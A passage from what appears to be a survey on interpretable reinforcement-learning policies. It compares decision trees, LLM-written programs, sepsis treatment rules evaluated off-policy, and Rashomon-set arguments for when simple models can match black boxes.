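A larger tree that scores less than a smaller one suggests a search gap, as with VIPER on Frozenlake 8x8, though some of the difference may be noise because the standard deviations are around 100 or more. But a modeller who had stopped pruning at the first big drop would have missed a 32-leaf tree that passes the mark.

### Pixels, objects and concepts

In Atari games, an agent must also work out from pixels where the objects are. A network typically receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values. To play Pong, an agent has to detect whether the ball is above or below its paddle. A test on one pixel shows only whether that spot is bright, and the bright object could be the ball, a paddle or part of the score. A decision tree that tests single pixels would need separate tests for all the places where the ball and paddle might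 be.

If software supplies the positions of the objects instead, the state of Pong shrinks to 20 numbers, and distilled trees can beat Kohler and colleagues' mark of 14 (a perfect score is 21). Unless the features include the difference in height between the ball and the paddle, an ordinary tree still needs several thresholds to compare the two heights, as with the diagonal border in the maze.

Some games remain complex even when described by their objects. Kohler and colleagues list 188 inputs for Space Invaders and 452 for Breakout, whose wall has many bricks.

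Other methods use a network to turn the image into a few features, which moves the hidden complexity into that network. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, compress each image from Ms. Pac-Man into 16 numbers and fit a tree to them. One decision checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 at most 6,694.608, and then takes action 7. A person can follow these steps without learning whether the agent is chasing a pellet or avoiding a ghost. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) describes a later version that fits its trees to many more of the network's decisions but still uses 16 features from a network.

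Features with names are easier to understand. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains networks to detect named concepts, then trains a policy that takes only those concepts as input. The detectors for Pong are at least 95% accurate. But the policy is a network with two layers of 256 units, so a person can learn what information it receives but can't trace how it reaches a decision. To preserve information, the detectors also pass on raw scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and those scores may carry details that the concepts' names don't cover.

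*Prism* (2026) assigns each Go position to one of a set of numbered concepts, and that concept determines the agent's move. This restriction didn't measurably lower performance, and the agent won every game against GnuGo, a conventional Go program. When random legal moves replaced the agent's choices in the 15% of positions assigned to one concept, its win rate fell to 52%. The same change for the most common concept, which applied in 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9 percentage points. Tests like these measure how much a concept matters, but they don't show what it means or how the network recognises it.

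Some readable policies work without a hidden detector. The programs in *Scheduling That Speaks* assign factory jobs to machines using five concepts that simple code calculates. "Available machine ratio", for example, is 0.5 when five of ten machines are free. One program has two if-conditions, each a weighted sum of the five concepts, and uses them to choose among three standard scheduling rules. Programs of this kind did better than deep reinforcement-learning methods on public benchmarks. A person can trace a decision from the raw state to the action, though the standard rules also contain a lot of expert knowledge.

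### Programs written by language models

Language models provide a new way to search for readable policies by writing a policy as code and revising it based on how it fails. *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?* describes a simple version called Prompted Policy Optimization (PromptPO). The model writes several candidate programs and some extra measures of success. PromptPO runs the programs, then prompts the model to improve on the best one, given its results. The study reports results that match or exceed those of standard reinforcement learning.

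Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, also give the model images of the policy's behaviour so it can identify patterns of failure. Their programs performed about as well as PPO on two standard control tasks. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, apply the approach to controlling fluid flow, where every simulation takes a lot of computation.

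A program that matches the network shows that a match is possible, regardless of how the program was found or whether the language model's training data covered the game.

Weng's experiments include a clear case. He asked Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI that ran the model GPT-5.4, to write a policy for the Atari game Breakout without using a neural network. The program finds the ball and the paddle, predicts where the ball will land after bouncing off the walls, and moves the paddle there. It improved in stages:

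- At 387 points, the paddle kept returning the ball along the same path, which no longer hit any bricks. The agent found this loop in a replay and added a rule: after a long time without reward, aim up to 12 pixels to one side. The score rose to 507.
- Fast, low balls made the paddle move too far ahead. A correction for them raised the score to 839.
- Near the end of the game, the sideways aim sometimes made the paddle miss. The agent reduced it as the ball came close, and the program scored 864, the maximum.

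The final program scored 864, the maximum, in all three test games. It first read positions from the game's memory, but the agent then replaced this with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by colour, and the image version also scored 864. At least on the games Weng tested, the program has no expressiveness gap, since a network could not score higher. It also has no hidden detector, because ordinary code locates the objects.

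His results on robots are harder to classify. For Ant, the agent wrote formulas that swing the legs in rhythm and correct the robot's balance. This program scored 3,162, less than the best linear policy. The agent then added a planner that simulates dozens of small corrections before every step, which raised the average to about 6,006. A similar combination scored 11,837 on HalfCheetah, about as much as the strong network from 2018. A person can read the code, but working out one action by hand would mean simulating the robot's body dozens of times, so these programs are interpretable in the same weak sense as a planner for the digit-shift problem.

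Weng also ran the agent on 57 Atari games without human help, three times for each game with memory readings and three times with images. He scaled the scores so that 1 was the level of a human player. Taking the better type of input for each game, the programs had a median score of 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two versions of PPO. With the best single run for each game, the programs' median was 1.18, but this favours them because it picks the luckiest attempt.

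A median is a poor guide to any particular game. The programs did relatively well on Asterix, Bowling and Tennis, but PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner, so a match on one game is evidence for that game only.

The programs, like trees, also need a size limit. Weng warns that an agent that keeps adding rules can produce code that even the agent can no longer maintain. He argues that the number of lines is a poor measure, since 500 well-organised lines may be easier to maintain than 80 in which every line affects the others. For the Atari runs, he told the agent to simplify the program after each new best score, much like pruning a tree, and to check that the score hadn't dropped. Nobody has yet tested whether people can follow the resulting programs.

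On Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of correct moves before any reward, the best run scored 400. Its program is a fixed list of 86 manoeuvres that uses almost no input from the screen. The list is readable, but it works only from one starting position and isn't a general policy for the game. Weng suggests that a better program would need to plan, remember and recover from mistakes. He hadn't tried models newer than GPT-5.4, so the low score may reflect the limits of that agent's search more than those of readable programs.

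## Treatment rules learned from patient records

Medicine is one of the fields where people most want policies they can read, but doctors can't try an unproven treatment policy on patients just to measure its return, the way anyone can rerun a Breakout program to see its score. Researchers therefore learn treatment rules from trials and hospital records, then use records again to estimate how well the rules would have worked. A rule's estimated return may be far from its true return, which adds a third source of error to the two gaps.

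Statisticians call a policy of this kind a dynamic treatment regime. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define it as a sequence of decision rules that respond to a patient's changing condition. One rule might set the first drug, and another might determine six weeks later whether to switch. The return is the average outcome that would result if every patient followed the regime.

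Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common test case. Every few hours, doctors decide how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give.

### Estimating the value of a rule nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from decisions that people made under another. A standard method, importance weighting, relies most on patients whose treatment happened to agree with the new policy. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the new policy chooses treatment a in state s, and μ(a | s) for the probability that clinicians chose it. The weight of patient i is the product over all of that patient's decisions:

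wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

If Yᵢ is the patient's outcome, the estimated return is Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Multiplying a weight for each decision makes the method unreliable. Suppose 640 patients each go through six decisions with two options, and clinicians choose each option half the time. A new rule that always picks the same option agrees with all six decisions for only 1 patient in 64, or about ten in total. These patients each have a total weight of 64, and the rest have a weight of 0. If 80% of patients would survive under the rule, the standard error of an estimate from ten patients is about 13 percentage points. With a single decision, 320 patients would agree with the rule and the standard error would be about 2 points.

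Dividing by the sum of the weights helps a little. If 14 patients happened to be treated as the rule recommends and 12 of them survived, the estimated survival rate would be 12/14, or 86%. Dividing by the number of patients instead would give 64 × 12/640, or 120%.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a patient's weight, is the number of equally weighted patients that would be about as informative as the weighted sample. Ten patients with equal weights count as ten, but one patient with a weight of 64 and nine with a weight of 1 count as 1.3. Some researchers remove extreme cases. For example, *Simultaneous Feature Selection for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens* excludes patients whose weighted outcome is above a cut-off. This reduces the variance but can bias the estimate, because whether a patient is excluded depends on the outcome.

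The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave more vasopressor to patients who looked worse in ways nobody wrote down, high doses will seem more harmful than they are, and adding more patients' records won't correct this.

### A random policy that seems to save 99% of patients

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) compares interpretable and black-box policies for treating sepsis, using the records of 11,482 intensive-care patients. Each patient has up to six decisions, and each decision is a choice among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The return is +100 if the patient survives and −100 otherwise.

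Matsson and colleagues build their readable policies from decision trees that predict what clinicians do. The simplest policy gives each patient the most common treatment among similar patients. A second picks at random from the three most common treatments, in proportion to how often clinicians use them, and a third picks whichever of the three had the best average outcome. They repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits of the data, each with about 2,300 test patients. The ranges below cover the middle half of the 50 estimates.

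| Policy | Estimated return | Range | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
| Tree, most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8 to 82.9 | 64.1 |
| Tree, random choice from top three | 75.1 | 73.7 to 76.6 | 628.9 |
| Tree, best outcome among top three | 85.3 | 68.5 to 95.5 | 6.9 |
| Q-learning on grouped states | 86.0 | 80.3 to 92.3 | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 70.9 to 98.9 | 1.7 |
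| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 76.3 to 88.2 | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 34.4 to 85.2 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 1.6 |

The deep Q-network's 15-point lead over the simplest tree policy, which corresponds to about 8 more survivors per 100 patients, is weak evidence that it is the better policy. By the same measure, choosing doses at random would be best of all and would save about 99% of patients. The random policy's estimate depends on one or two patients in each split. Since about 86% of all patients survived, those one or two usually did too, and the estimate comes out close to 100. The deep Q-network has almost the same effective sample size, so its score is hardly more reliable.

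The estimate for the simplest tree policy is more reliable because the policy stays close to what clinicians do. Readability doesn't explain the difference, since the version that looks for the best outcome uses the same trees and has an effective sample size of only 6.9. Staying close to current practice makes a policy easier to evaluate but limits how much it can improve on that practice. These results are therefore not enough to tell whether a readable sepsis policy matches a black box, and they are only weak evidence that the simplest tree policy beats the clinicians.

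Many studies have even less evidence. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review, found 26 studies that applied reinforcement learning to real patients. Nine of them relied entirely on the "U-curve" method, which checks whether mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, but the patients with very different doses may have been sicker. Two studies reported no evaluation at all. More recently, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, report high treatment accuracy for a framework they describe as interpretable, but treatment accuracy isn't an estimate of how many patients would survive.

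### If-then lists in simulated trials

With simulated patients, researchers can measure the true return of any rule. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, used simulations to compare short if-then lists with less restricted rules. Each clause in a list may test at most two measurements against thresholds. The method starts with the last stage of treatment and works backwards:

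1. Fit a flexible model that predicts the outcome of each treatment for each patient.
2. Choose a clause and a treatment for the patients it covers, supposing that everyone else gets the treatment the flexible model prefers. Zhang and colleagues describe the predicted loss as the price of interpretability, and the method keeps it low while favouring clauses that are simple and cover many patients.
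3. Repeat step 2 for the remaining patients until the list covers everyone.

Step 2 avoids a failure like the one in the XOR problem. Suppose a measurement x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and treatment A is better than B except when x is between 0 and 1. An earlier method chose each clause as if all the remaining patients would get a single treatment. It would give A to everybody, because no list with only one test does better. The newer method starts with "if x ≤ 0, give A", because the flexible model temporarily chooses treatments for the remaining patients. A second clause can then separate the patients between 0 and 1.

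Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets for each design and sample size. They compared the lists with several other methods, including linear models and random forests, which average many large trees. The table gives average true returns. The best possible returns are calculated from the rules of the simulations.

| Simulated trial | Best possible | List, 100 patients | Forest, 100 patients | List, 400 patients | Forest, 400 patients | Linear, 400 patients |
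|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Two stages, curved best rule | about 7.25 | 6.63 | 6.70 | 6.94 | 6.70 | 6.66 |
| II. Two stages, linear effects | – | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.75 |
| III. Three stages, one threshold each | 20 | 14.49 | 12.94 | 18.60 | 18.02 | 8.41 |
| IV. As III, with 47 extra irrelevant measurements | 20 | 13.38 | 11.47 | 18.84 | 17.04 | 8.61 |
| V. Ten stages, seven treatments | – | 23.68 | 17.83 | 26.80 | 24.73 | 16.65 |

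In trial III, the outcomes follow a complicated formula, but the best policy needs only one test at each stage, so it can be written as a list. With 400 patients, the expressiveness gap relative to the forest is 18.02 − 20 = −1.98, and the search gap is 20 − 18.60 = 1.40. The learned list therefore outperforms the forest by 0.58, and its entire shortfall from the optimum comes from learning with limited data.

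Trial I is the case where the true rule lies outside the class. The best second treatment depends on the sum of two squared measurements and on the first outcome, so its boundary is curved and a short list can only approximate it. Giving everyone the same second treatment earns 6.70. With 400 patients, the lists gained a little under half of the possible improvement over that baseline, and the forests gained none. The best list must earn at least 6.94, so even here the expressiveness gap is negative relative to the forest, and it is at most about 0.31 relative to the optimum.

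These results probably make the lists look somewhat better than they are, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the lists but ran the forests with default settings. They also did not test the flexible model from step 1 as a policy, which would have been the most direct way to measure how much performance the lists lost. The lists' advantage in small samples does fit the idea that noise favours simple models.

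They also applied the method to a trial of antidepressants for bipolar disorder. For the first stage, the list assigns bupropion to patients with a depression score above 8.625, paroxetine to non-white patients with a score of 4.875 or less, and a placebo to everyone else. A reader can see that the rule depends on race and ask whether there is a medical reason for that.

Tao, Wang and Almirall (2018) also work backwards from the last stage, but build a decision tree for each stage, in *Tree-based reinforcement learning for estimating optimal dynamic treatment regimes*. They choose each test in a tree by its estimated effect on patients' outcomes rather than by how well it predicts what doctors did. They report good results in simulations and use the method to find treatment rules for adolescents with substance use disorders.

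### Regret against the best rule in the class

Stronger guarantees exist when there is only one decision to make. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, study rules that decide whether or not to treat each person. They define the regret of a learned rule π̂ as

R(π̂) = max V(π) − V(π̂)

where V is the true value of a rule and the maximum runs over the rules in the chosen class Π. This is the search gap under another name, with the error from limited data included.

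Their method gives each patient a score that estimates the benefit of treatment. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of survival with treatment and 60% without, and 80% of similar patients got the treatment. If this patient got it and survived, the score is

(0.70 − 0.60) + (1 − 0.70) / 0.80 = 0.475

The first part is the predicted benefit. The second corrects that prediction using the actual outcome, with a weight that depends on how common the treatment was. Such scores are called doubly robust because an error in one of the two models matters less when the other is accurate. For each rule in Π, the method adds the scores of the patients the rule treats and subtracts the scores of the rest, then picks the rule with the highest total.

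Under certain conditions, the regret is at most on the order of √(VC(Π)/n), where n is the number of patients and VC(Π) is the VC dimension of the class Π. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of patients for whom it can produce every possible pattern of treatment. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the bound. Athey and Wager also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

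Low regret is not evidence that the class contains a good rule. Suppose a drug raises survival by 10 points in half of patients and lowers it by 10 points in the other half, and Π contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one". Both rules have the same value, so the regret is zero whatever the data. Treating only the patients who benefit would raise average survival 5 points above either rule, and more data would not close this expressiveness gap. Larger trees can shrink the gap, but they raise the VC dimension, which weakens the guarantee on regret.

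The guarantee also applies only to methods that find the highest-scoring rule exactly, and building a tree one test at a time may not find it. In *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) provide two exact searches for trees, one using a mixed-integer program and one designed for this problem, and extend the theory to more than two treatments. For large problems, they limit the number of thresholds the search considers.

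These results still help to measure the expressiveness gap in a large data set. If an exact search has made the regret small, most of any remaining shortfall from a black box must come from the form of the rule. The theorem doesn't give the size of that shortfall, so measuring it requires training the black box and evaluating both rules on new patients.

### A small tree for septic shock

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, applied a policy tree to a single decision about sepsis. Their 2,415 patients had all started on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. The choice was whether to continue with it alone, add vasopressin or add epinephrine. The tree has two levels of tests:

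- If the highest vasopressor dose in the previous six hours was at most 0.16 (in micrograms per kilogram per minute), patients over 60 get epinephrine and the others stay on norepinephrine alone.
- If the dose was higher, patients with a blood pressure of 57 or less get vasopressin and the others get epinephrine.

On the patients used to build it, the tree had an estimated mortality of 27.9%, compared with 47.3% under the clinicians' choices. Trees built on four-fifths of the patients and tested on the rest had an estimated mortality of 37.9%, so 10 percentage points of the apparent benefit came from fitting the tree to chance patterns in the data.

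Adding epinephrine for everyone had an estimated mortality of 37.0%, which is 0.9 points lower than the tree's. That rule is a tree with no tests, so there is no evidence here that the tests help. But the 95% confidence interval for the rule's mortality runs from 29.4% to 47.6%, so the difference means little. The tree was also unstable. When the researchers resampled the patients, no test came first in more than about 20% of the trees.

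Being able to read the tree was still useful, because the researchers could see that it tends to recommend epinephrine for older patients. They consider this at odds with the drug's links to heart attacks and poor circulation. They present the tree as a summary of patterns in the data and advise against using it to treat patients. They didn't compare it with a black-box policy.

### When does a treatment rule match?

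Suppose someone had trained a black box on these patients, and its estimated mortality was 2 percentage points lower than the tree's, with a standard error of 4 points for the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the tree's excess mortality would run from about −6 to 10 points. A standard test would find no significant difference, but that would not be evidence that the two policies perform equally, especially in a small study, because the tree could still cause almost ten extra deaths per 100 patients.

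To show a match, the researchers first need to choose the tolerance ε, called an equivalence margin in this setting. The tree matches if the whole interval for its shortfall lies below ε. With a margin of 3 points, the tree fails because the upper limit is 10. Even if the estimated shortfall were zero, passing would require a standard error of about 1.5 points or less, which would take roughly seven times as many patients.

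Researchers must set the margin before they see the results, so that they can't choose one just wide enough to include the interval. The margin should reflect how many extra deaths doctors and patients would accept in return for a rule they can check.

Among patients on low doses in the septic shock study, adding epinephrine changed estimated mortality by −10.9 points in the main database and −13.7 points in a second one. The difference is within the 5-point tolerance that Zhang, Han and colleagues marked on their chart. But the interval in the second database runs from −48 to +9 points, so the true effects could be very different, and the researchers call the result too imprecise to count as confirmation.

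A comparison of two rules can be more precise than their separate estimates suggest. When the tree and the black box recommend the same treatment for a patient, the difference between them is zero, so only patients for whom the recommendations differ add to the uncertainty. Studies should therefore report an interval for the difference itself.

When intervals are wide, the outcome also depends on which side has the burden of proof. In the example with a margin of 3 points, an interval from −6 to 10 is too wide to show either that the tree matches the black box or that it falls short by more than the margin, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose.

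## A test from supervised learning: counting the good models

The test needed for challenge 10.2 can be based on one from supervised learning, where researchers judge how likely they are to find a good simple model by how many good models of any kind exist. If there are many good models, some are probably simple.

### The share of good models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error on the training data is within a tolerance θ of the lowest error in the class:

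error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that lies in this set.

The survey that posed challenge 10.2 illustrates the ratio with decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. Ten examples lie on a line between 0 and 1. A stump predicts "yes" if x is at most some threshold a, and "no" otherwise, and it is good if it gets no more than two of the ten examples wrong. The good thresholds cover 0.4 of the line, so the Rashomon ratio is 0.4. But moving a threshold within the gap between two neighbouring examples changes no prediction, so the ten examples allow only 11 different sets of predictions. Three of these are good, so a modeller who counts sets of predictions instead of measuring thresholds gets a ratio of 3/11, or about 0.27.

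The ratio also depends on what the modeller puts in the class. If thresholds could run from 0 to 2 and none of the new ones were good, the ratio would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the good stumps would be the same. This makes it hard to compare ratios for different classes.

### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, work out when a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. They begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample from a larger class of complex ones. If a share r of the complex class is good, the chance that none of n simple models is good is about (1 − r)ⁿ. With 1,000 simple models and an r of 0.53%, this chance is about 0.5%. With 100,000 simple models, an r of 0.0053% gives the same chance.

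Real simple models are not a random sample, so their main theorem uses distances between models instead. It assumes the following:

- The simple class is part of the complex class, as single trees are part of the class of boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many trees.
- Every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ.
- The set of good complex models is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, i.e. some model together with every model within δ of it.
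- The loss is bounded and smooth, so that on any example the losses of two models differ by at most K times the distance between the models.
- The training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

The first three assumptions imply that a good simple model exists. The model at the centre of the ball is good, so a simple model lies within δ of it. That simple model is inside the ball, where every model is good. If the set has room for several balls that don't overlap, each contains a different good simple model. The last two assumptions are needed to show that these models will do about as well on new data as on the training data.

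Smoothness also means that a simple model within δ of the best complex model has an error at most Kδ higher. If Kδ is no more than θ, the simple model is good, however small the rest of the Rashomon set may be. For classifiers, if distance is the share of examples on which two models disagree, K is 1 for the average error, because two classifiers that disagree on 3% of examples can't differ in accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. A class of small trees that can copy the best complex model on 97% of examples therefore contains a match at a tolerance of 5 points. If the trees can copy it on only 92%, this argument fails, because the error could be up to 8 points higher. A large Rashomon set may then help, since Kδ is a worst case and a ball of radius δ may fit somewhere else in the set.

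The approximation assumption is the hardest to check in advance. Approximation theory has general results, such as that piecewise constant functions, including decision trees, can approximate smooth functions, but these results put no limit on the size of the tree. They don't establish whether trees with eight leaves come close enough on a given data set, which is nearly the question the modeller started with.

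### Five algorithms on 38 data sets

Semenova and colleagues also propose a check that takes much less computation. The modeller runs several different algorithms, and if they all perform about equally well without overfitting, a simple model probably exists and is worth searching for. The researchers reason that a large Rashomon set can contain models produced by very different algorithms.

They tested this on 38 classification data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection, most of them with 15 to 25 features. The five algorithms were logistic regression and CART, which represented the simpler classes, and random forests, gradient boosted trees and support vector machines. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 trees of depth 7 for each split of the data and counted a tree as good if its error was within 5 percentage points of the lowest error any algorithm achieved.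 On the data sets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms' training results were within about 5 points of one another, and training and test errors differed by no more than about 5 points.

A "large" ratio here was about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent, and a small one was 10⁻⁴⁰ per cent or less. The ratios are tiny mainly because there are so many trees. A full tree of depth 7 has 128 leaves, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to give each leaf one of two labels. If only one assignment were good for each choice of tests, the ratio could not exceed about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ per cent. With ratios this small, the random-sample argument would need more than 10³⁹ simple models, far more than the number of depth-3 trees on a few dozen yes-or-no features. That argument therefore can't explain why simple models did well on these data sets, and any explanation has to rely on how closely simple models approximate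 complex ones.

The result is a correlation showing that algorithms tend to agree when the ratio is large. A modeller who uses the check reasons in the opposite direction, inferring from agreement that the ratio is large and therefore that a good simple model exists. Semenova and colleagues note that other data sets or ways of measuring the Rashomon set might give different results, and that depth-7 trees may poorly represent the complex class on images.

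The strength of the evidence from agreement also depends on which algorithms agree. Random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines might all recognise handwritten digits well from pixels, even though no small tree could. Their agreement would show only that the problem has several complicated solutions. If logistic regression and CART do as well as the others, the evidence for a simple model is much stronger, but the modeller then already has a fairly simple model and only needs to find out how much smaller it could be.

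For decision trees on tabular data, it is becoming practical to list the good models directly, and a modeller who can do this doesn't need indirect evidence that good small trees exist. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that approximates the whole Rashomon set of sparse trees with far less time and memory than earlier methods, and regularly recovers almost all of it.

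### Why noisy labels favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, look for the reason that Rashomon ratios are often large for data about people. Their answer is noise in the labels. Whether somebody commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on chance events that no record contains, and clerks also make mistakes. Estimates of label noise in real data sets range from 8% to 38.5%. The argument has four steps:

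1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of examples, and a quarter of the labels then flip at random. The model is now wrong on 30%. The variance of a right-or-wrong score with error rate e is e(1 − e), so it rises from 0.09 to 0.21.
2. When the loss varies more, the training error is a worse guide to the error on new data. The main term in their bound on this difference grows with the square root of the variance, so in the example it grows by about half.
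3. An analyst who notices the difference during validation switches to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to real data and used cross-validation to choose the depth of CART's trees, the chosen depth fell.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. As the depth limit rises, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones. They prove this for trees under certain assumptions and find the same pattern on 19 data sets.

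Step 3 is a decision by the analyst, so the argument explains why careful analysts end up with simple models but doesn't say how simple those models can be. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, put a number on it. They consider methods that minimise the error plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity, such as each leaf of a tree. If every label flips with probability ρ, a model with error L on the original labels has an expected error on the noisy ones of

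(1 − ρ)L + ρ(1 − L) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

The constant ρ is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2ρ shows that minimising the penalised error on the noisy labels is the same as minimising

L + λ/(1 − 2ρ) × (number of leaves)

on the original ones. With λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.25, the effective penalty is 0.02, so an extra leaf has to add 2 percentage points of accuracy on the original labels to be worthwhile, instead of 1. The table applies this to two made-up trees. The larger one gains 1.5 points for each extra leaf, so it is the better choice without noise but not with it.

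| Tree | Error, original labels | Error plus penalty | Error, 25% of labels flipped | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 leaves | 20% | 0.24 | 35% | 0.39 |
| 8 leaves | 14% | 0.22 | 32% | 0.40 |

The larger tree is still more accurate on the noisy labels, but by 3 points instead of 6. With ρ = 0.25, a simple model that is within 5 points of the black box on noisy labels may be up to 10 points worse on the original ones. If the noise comes from randomness in the outcomes themselves, the 5-point difference is the one that matters, because the noisy labels record what really happens. If it comes from clerical errors, the gap in real mistakes is larger than the gap measured on the noisy labels.

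Noise also narrows the gap in accuracy between features. If one yes-or-no feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and another 70%, flipping a quarter of the labels reduces these figures to 70% and 60%. More features are then nearly as good as the best one, and more models can use at least one of them.

Boner and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels in data sets on reoffending and credit. The best trees lost leaves roughly as the formula predicts, while their accuracy on held-out data without the added noise was very stable. In slides about the work, Boner and colleagues list eight such data sets on which trees with 4 to 10 leaves reach black-box accuracy. The theorem assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. It also averages over all the ways the noise could fall, which the experiment imitated by combining 250 noisy copies of each data set. The best tree for one small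 data set may therefore differ from the best tree on average.

If noise makes simple models competitive, they may be less competitive without it. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) writes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise. Her example is computer vision, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair and very complex networks dominate. She contrasts this with her own work on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, where the data were extremely noisy and no complex method improved on logistic regression.

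### Distances between policies

Applying the theorem to reinforcement learning requires a distance between policies, and defining one is the first difficulty. In supervised learning, every model is given the same examples, but a policy partly determines which states it encounters, so the distance between two policies depends on which policy's states the modeller uses.

The four-cell grid shows how large the difference can be. The copy that gets stuck in the top-right cell differs from an optimal tree only in that cell. Using the discounted visits from earlier, the two policies disagree on about 0.5% of the optimal tree's visits and about 50% of the copy's, because the copy never leaves the cell.

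The copy's return is 49.25 lower. If the modeller measures distance in the optimal tree's states, K has to be almost 10,000 to account for this loss, compared with 1 for a classifier's accuracy. With a K that large, a simple policy would have to agree with the optimal one in about 99.95% of visits to guarantee a shortfall of no more than 5. If the modeller measures distance in the copy's states instead, K only has to be about 99, but a test meant to come before the search can't use those states, because they are unknown until someone has found the simple policy and run it.

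With the optimal tree's states, the theorem reduces to the claim that a simple policy earns almost as much reward as a good policy if it copies that policy almost perfectly. Like VIPER's guarantee, it can't be used to detect a simple policy that acts differently from the black box but earns as much.

The approximation can also fail. In the digit-shift problem, any tree with a few leaves disagrees with the optimal policy in about half of all states, so the theorem doesn't apply, and no small tree does well. A small tree is more likely to do well where mistakes are easy to undo, because a policy can then differ from a good one in many states and still be good.

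A modeller can still count good policies in a small class. In the grid, two of the 32 one-test trees are optimal, and the next best earn only half as much. The Rashomon ratio is therefore 2/32, or 6.25%, for any tolerance below 49. Semenova, Rudin and Parr expect good models to be easier to find when the ratio is large. Yet Q-learning found an optimal one-test tree in only about 3% of runs, less often than picking one of the 32 trees at random would.

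This also weakens the check based on agreement between algorithms. Reinforcement-learning algorithms often score differently because one of them trained badly, so a gap between them is little evidence about the problem itself. On Vos and Verwer's traffic-light task, the two networks scored very differently, and a modeller who took this as a bad sign would have missed a small tree that scores close to the better network. Agreement can also mislead. In the digit-shift problem, small trees and ordinary networks score alike but fall well short of the optimum.

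### Noise in simulators

Many of the standard simulators are largely deterministic, so the argument from noisy labels gives no reason to expect simple policies there. Simple policies still exist for some tasks, such as the Breakout program and the linear walking policies.

One possible reason is that a task can have many good policies even without noise, as mazes do. But having many optimal policies doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple. Mansour and colleagues had to prove separately that a simple one exists, using the shape of the obstacles.

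Randomly flipping labels moves every model's expected error towards one half by the same factor, so the models keep their order. Other problems have random transitions, which can change the order of the policies because they change where the agent goes. A short route beside a hole is the best one on firm ground but may be the worst on slippery ice, where a good policy might need extra tests to stay safe. If every move in a maze is equally likely to fail, though, the optimal policy stays the same. Random transitions can therefore make the best policy more complicated, make it simpler or leave its complexity unchanged.

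Noise in the rewards is a closer equivalent. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, as in the XOR problem, and its sign flips with probability ρ. This multiplies the expected reward at each step, and therefore the expected return of every policy, by 1 − 2ρ. If the modeller subtracts a penalty λ for each leaf, the noise has the same effect as raising the penalty to λ/(1 − 2ρ), as in classification. But the returns of the random and optimal policies shrink by the same factor, so normalised returns don't change, and a tree that was too far from the optimum on that scale still is.

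The theory fits best when each person gets only one decision, as with the treatment rules Athey and Wager study. Such a rule doesn't affect which patients arrive, and their outcomes are noisy in the way Semenova and colleagues describe. When a patient's treatment affects the next decision, the problem with distances returns.

### Identical behaviour

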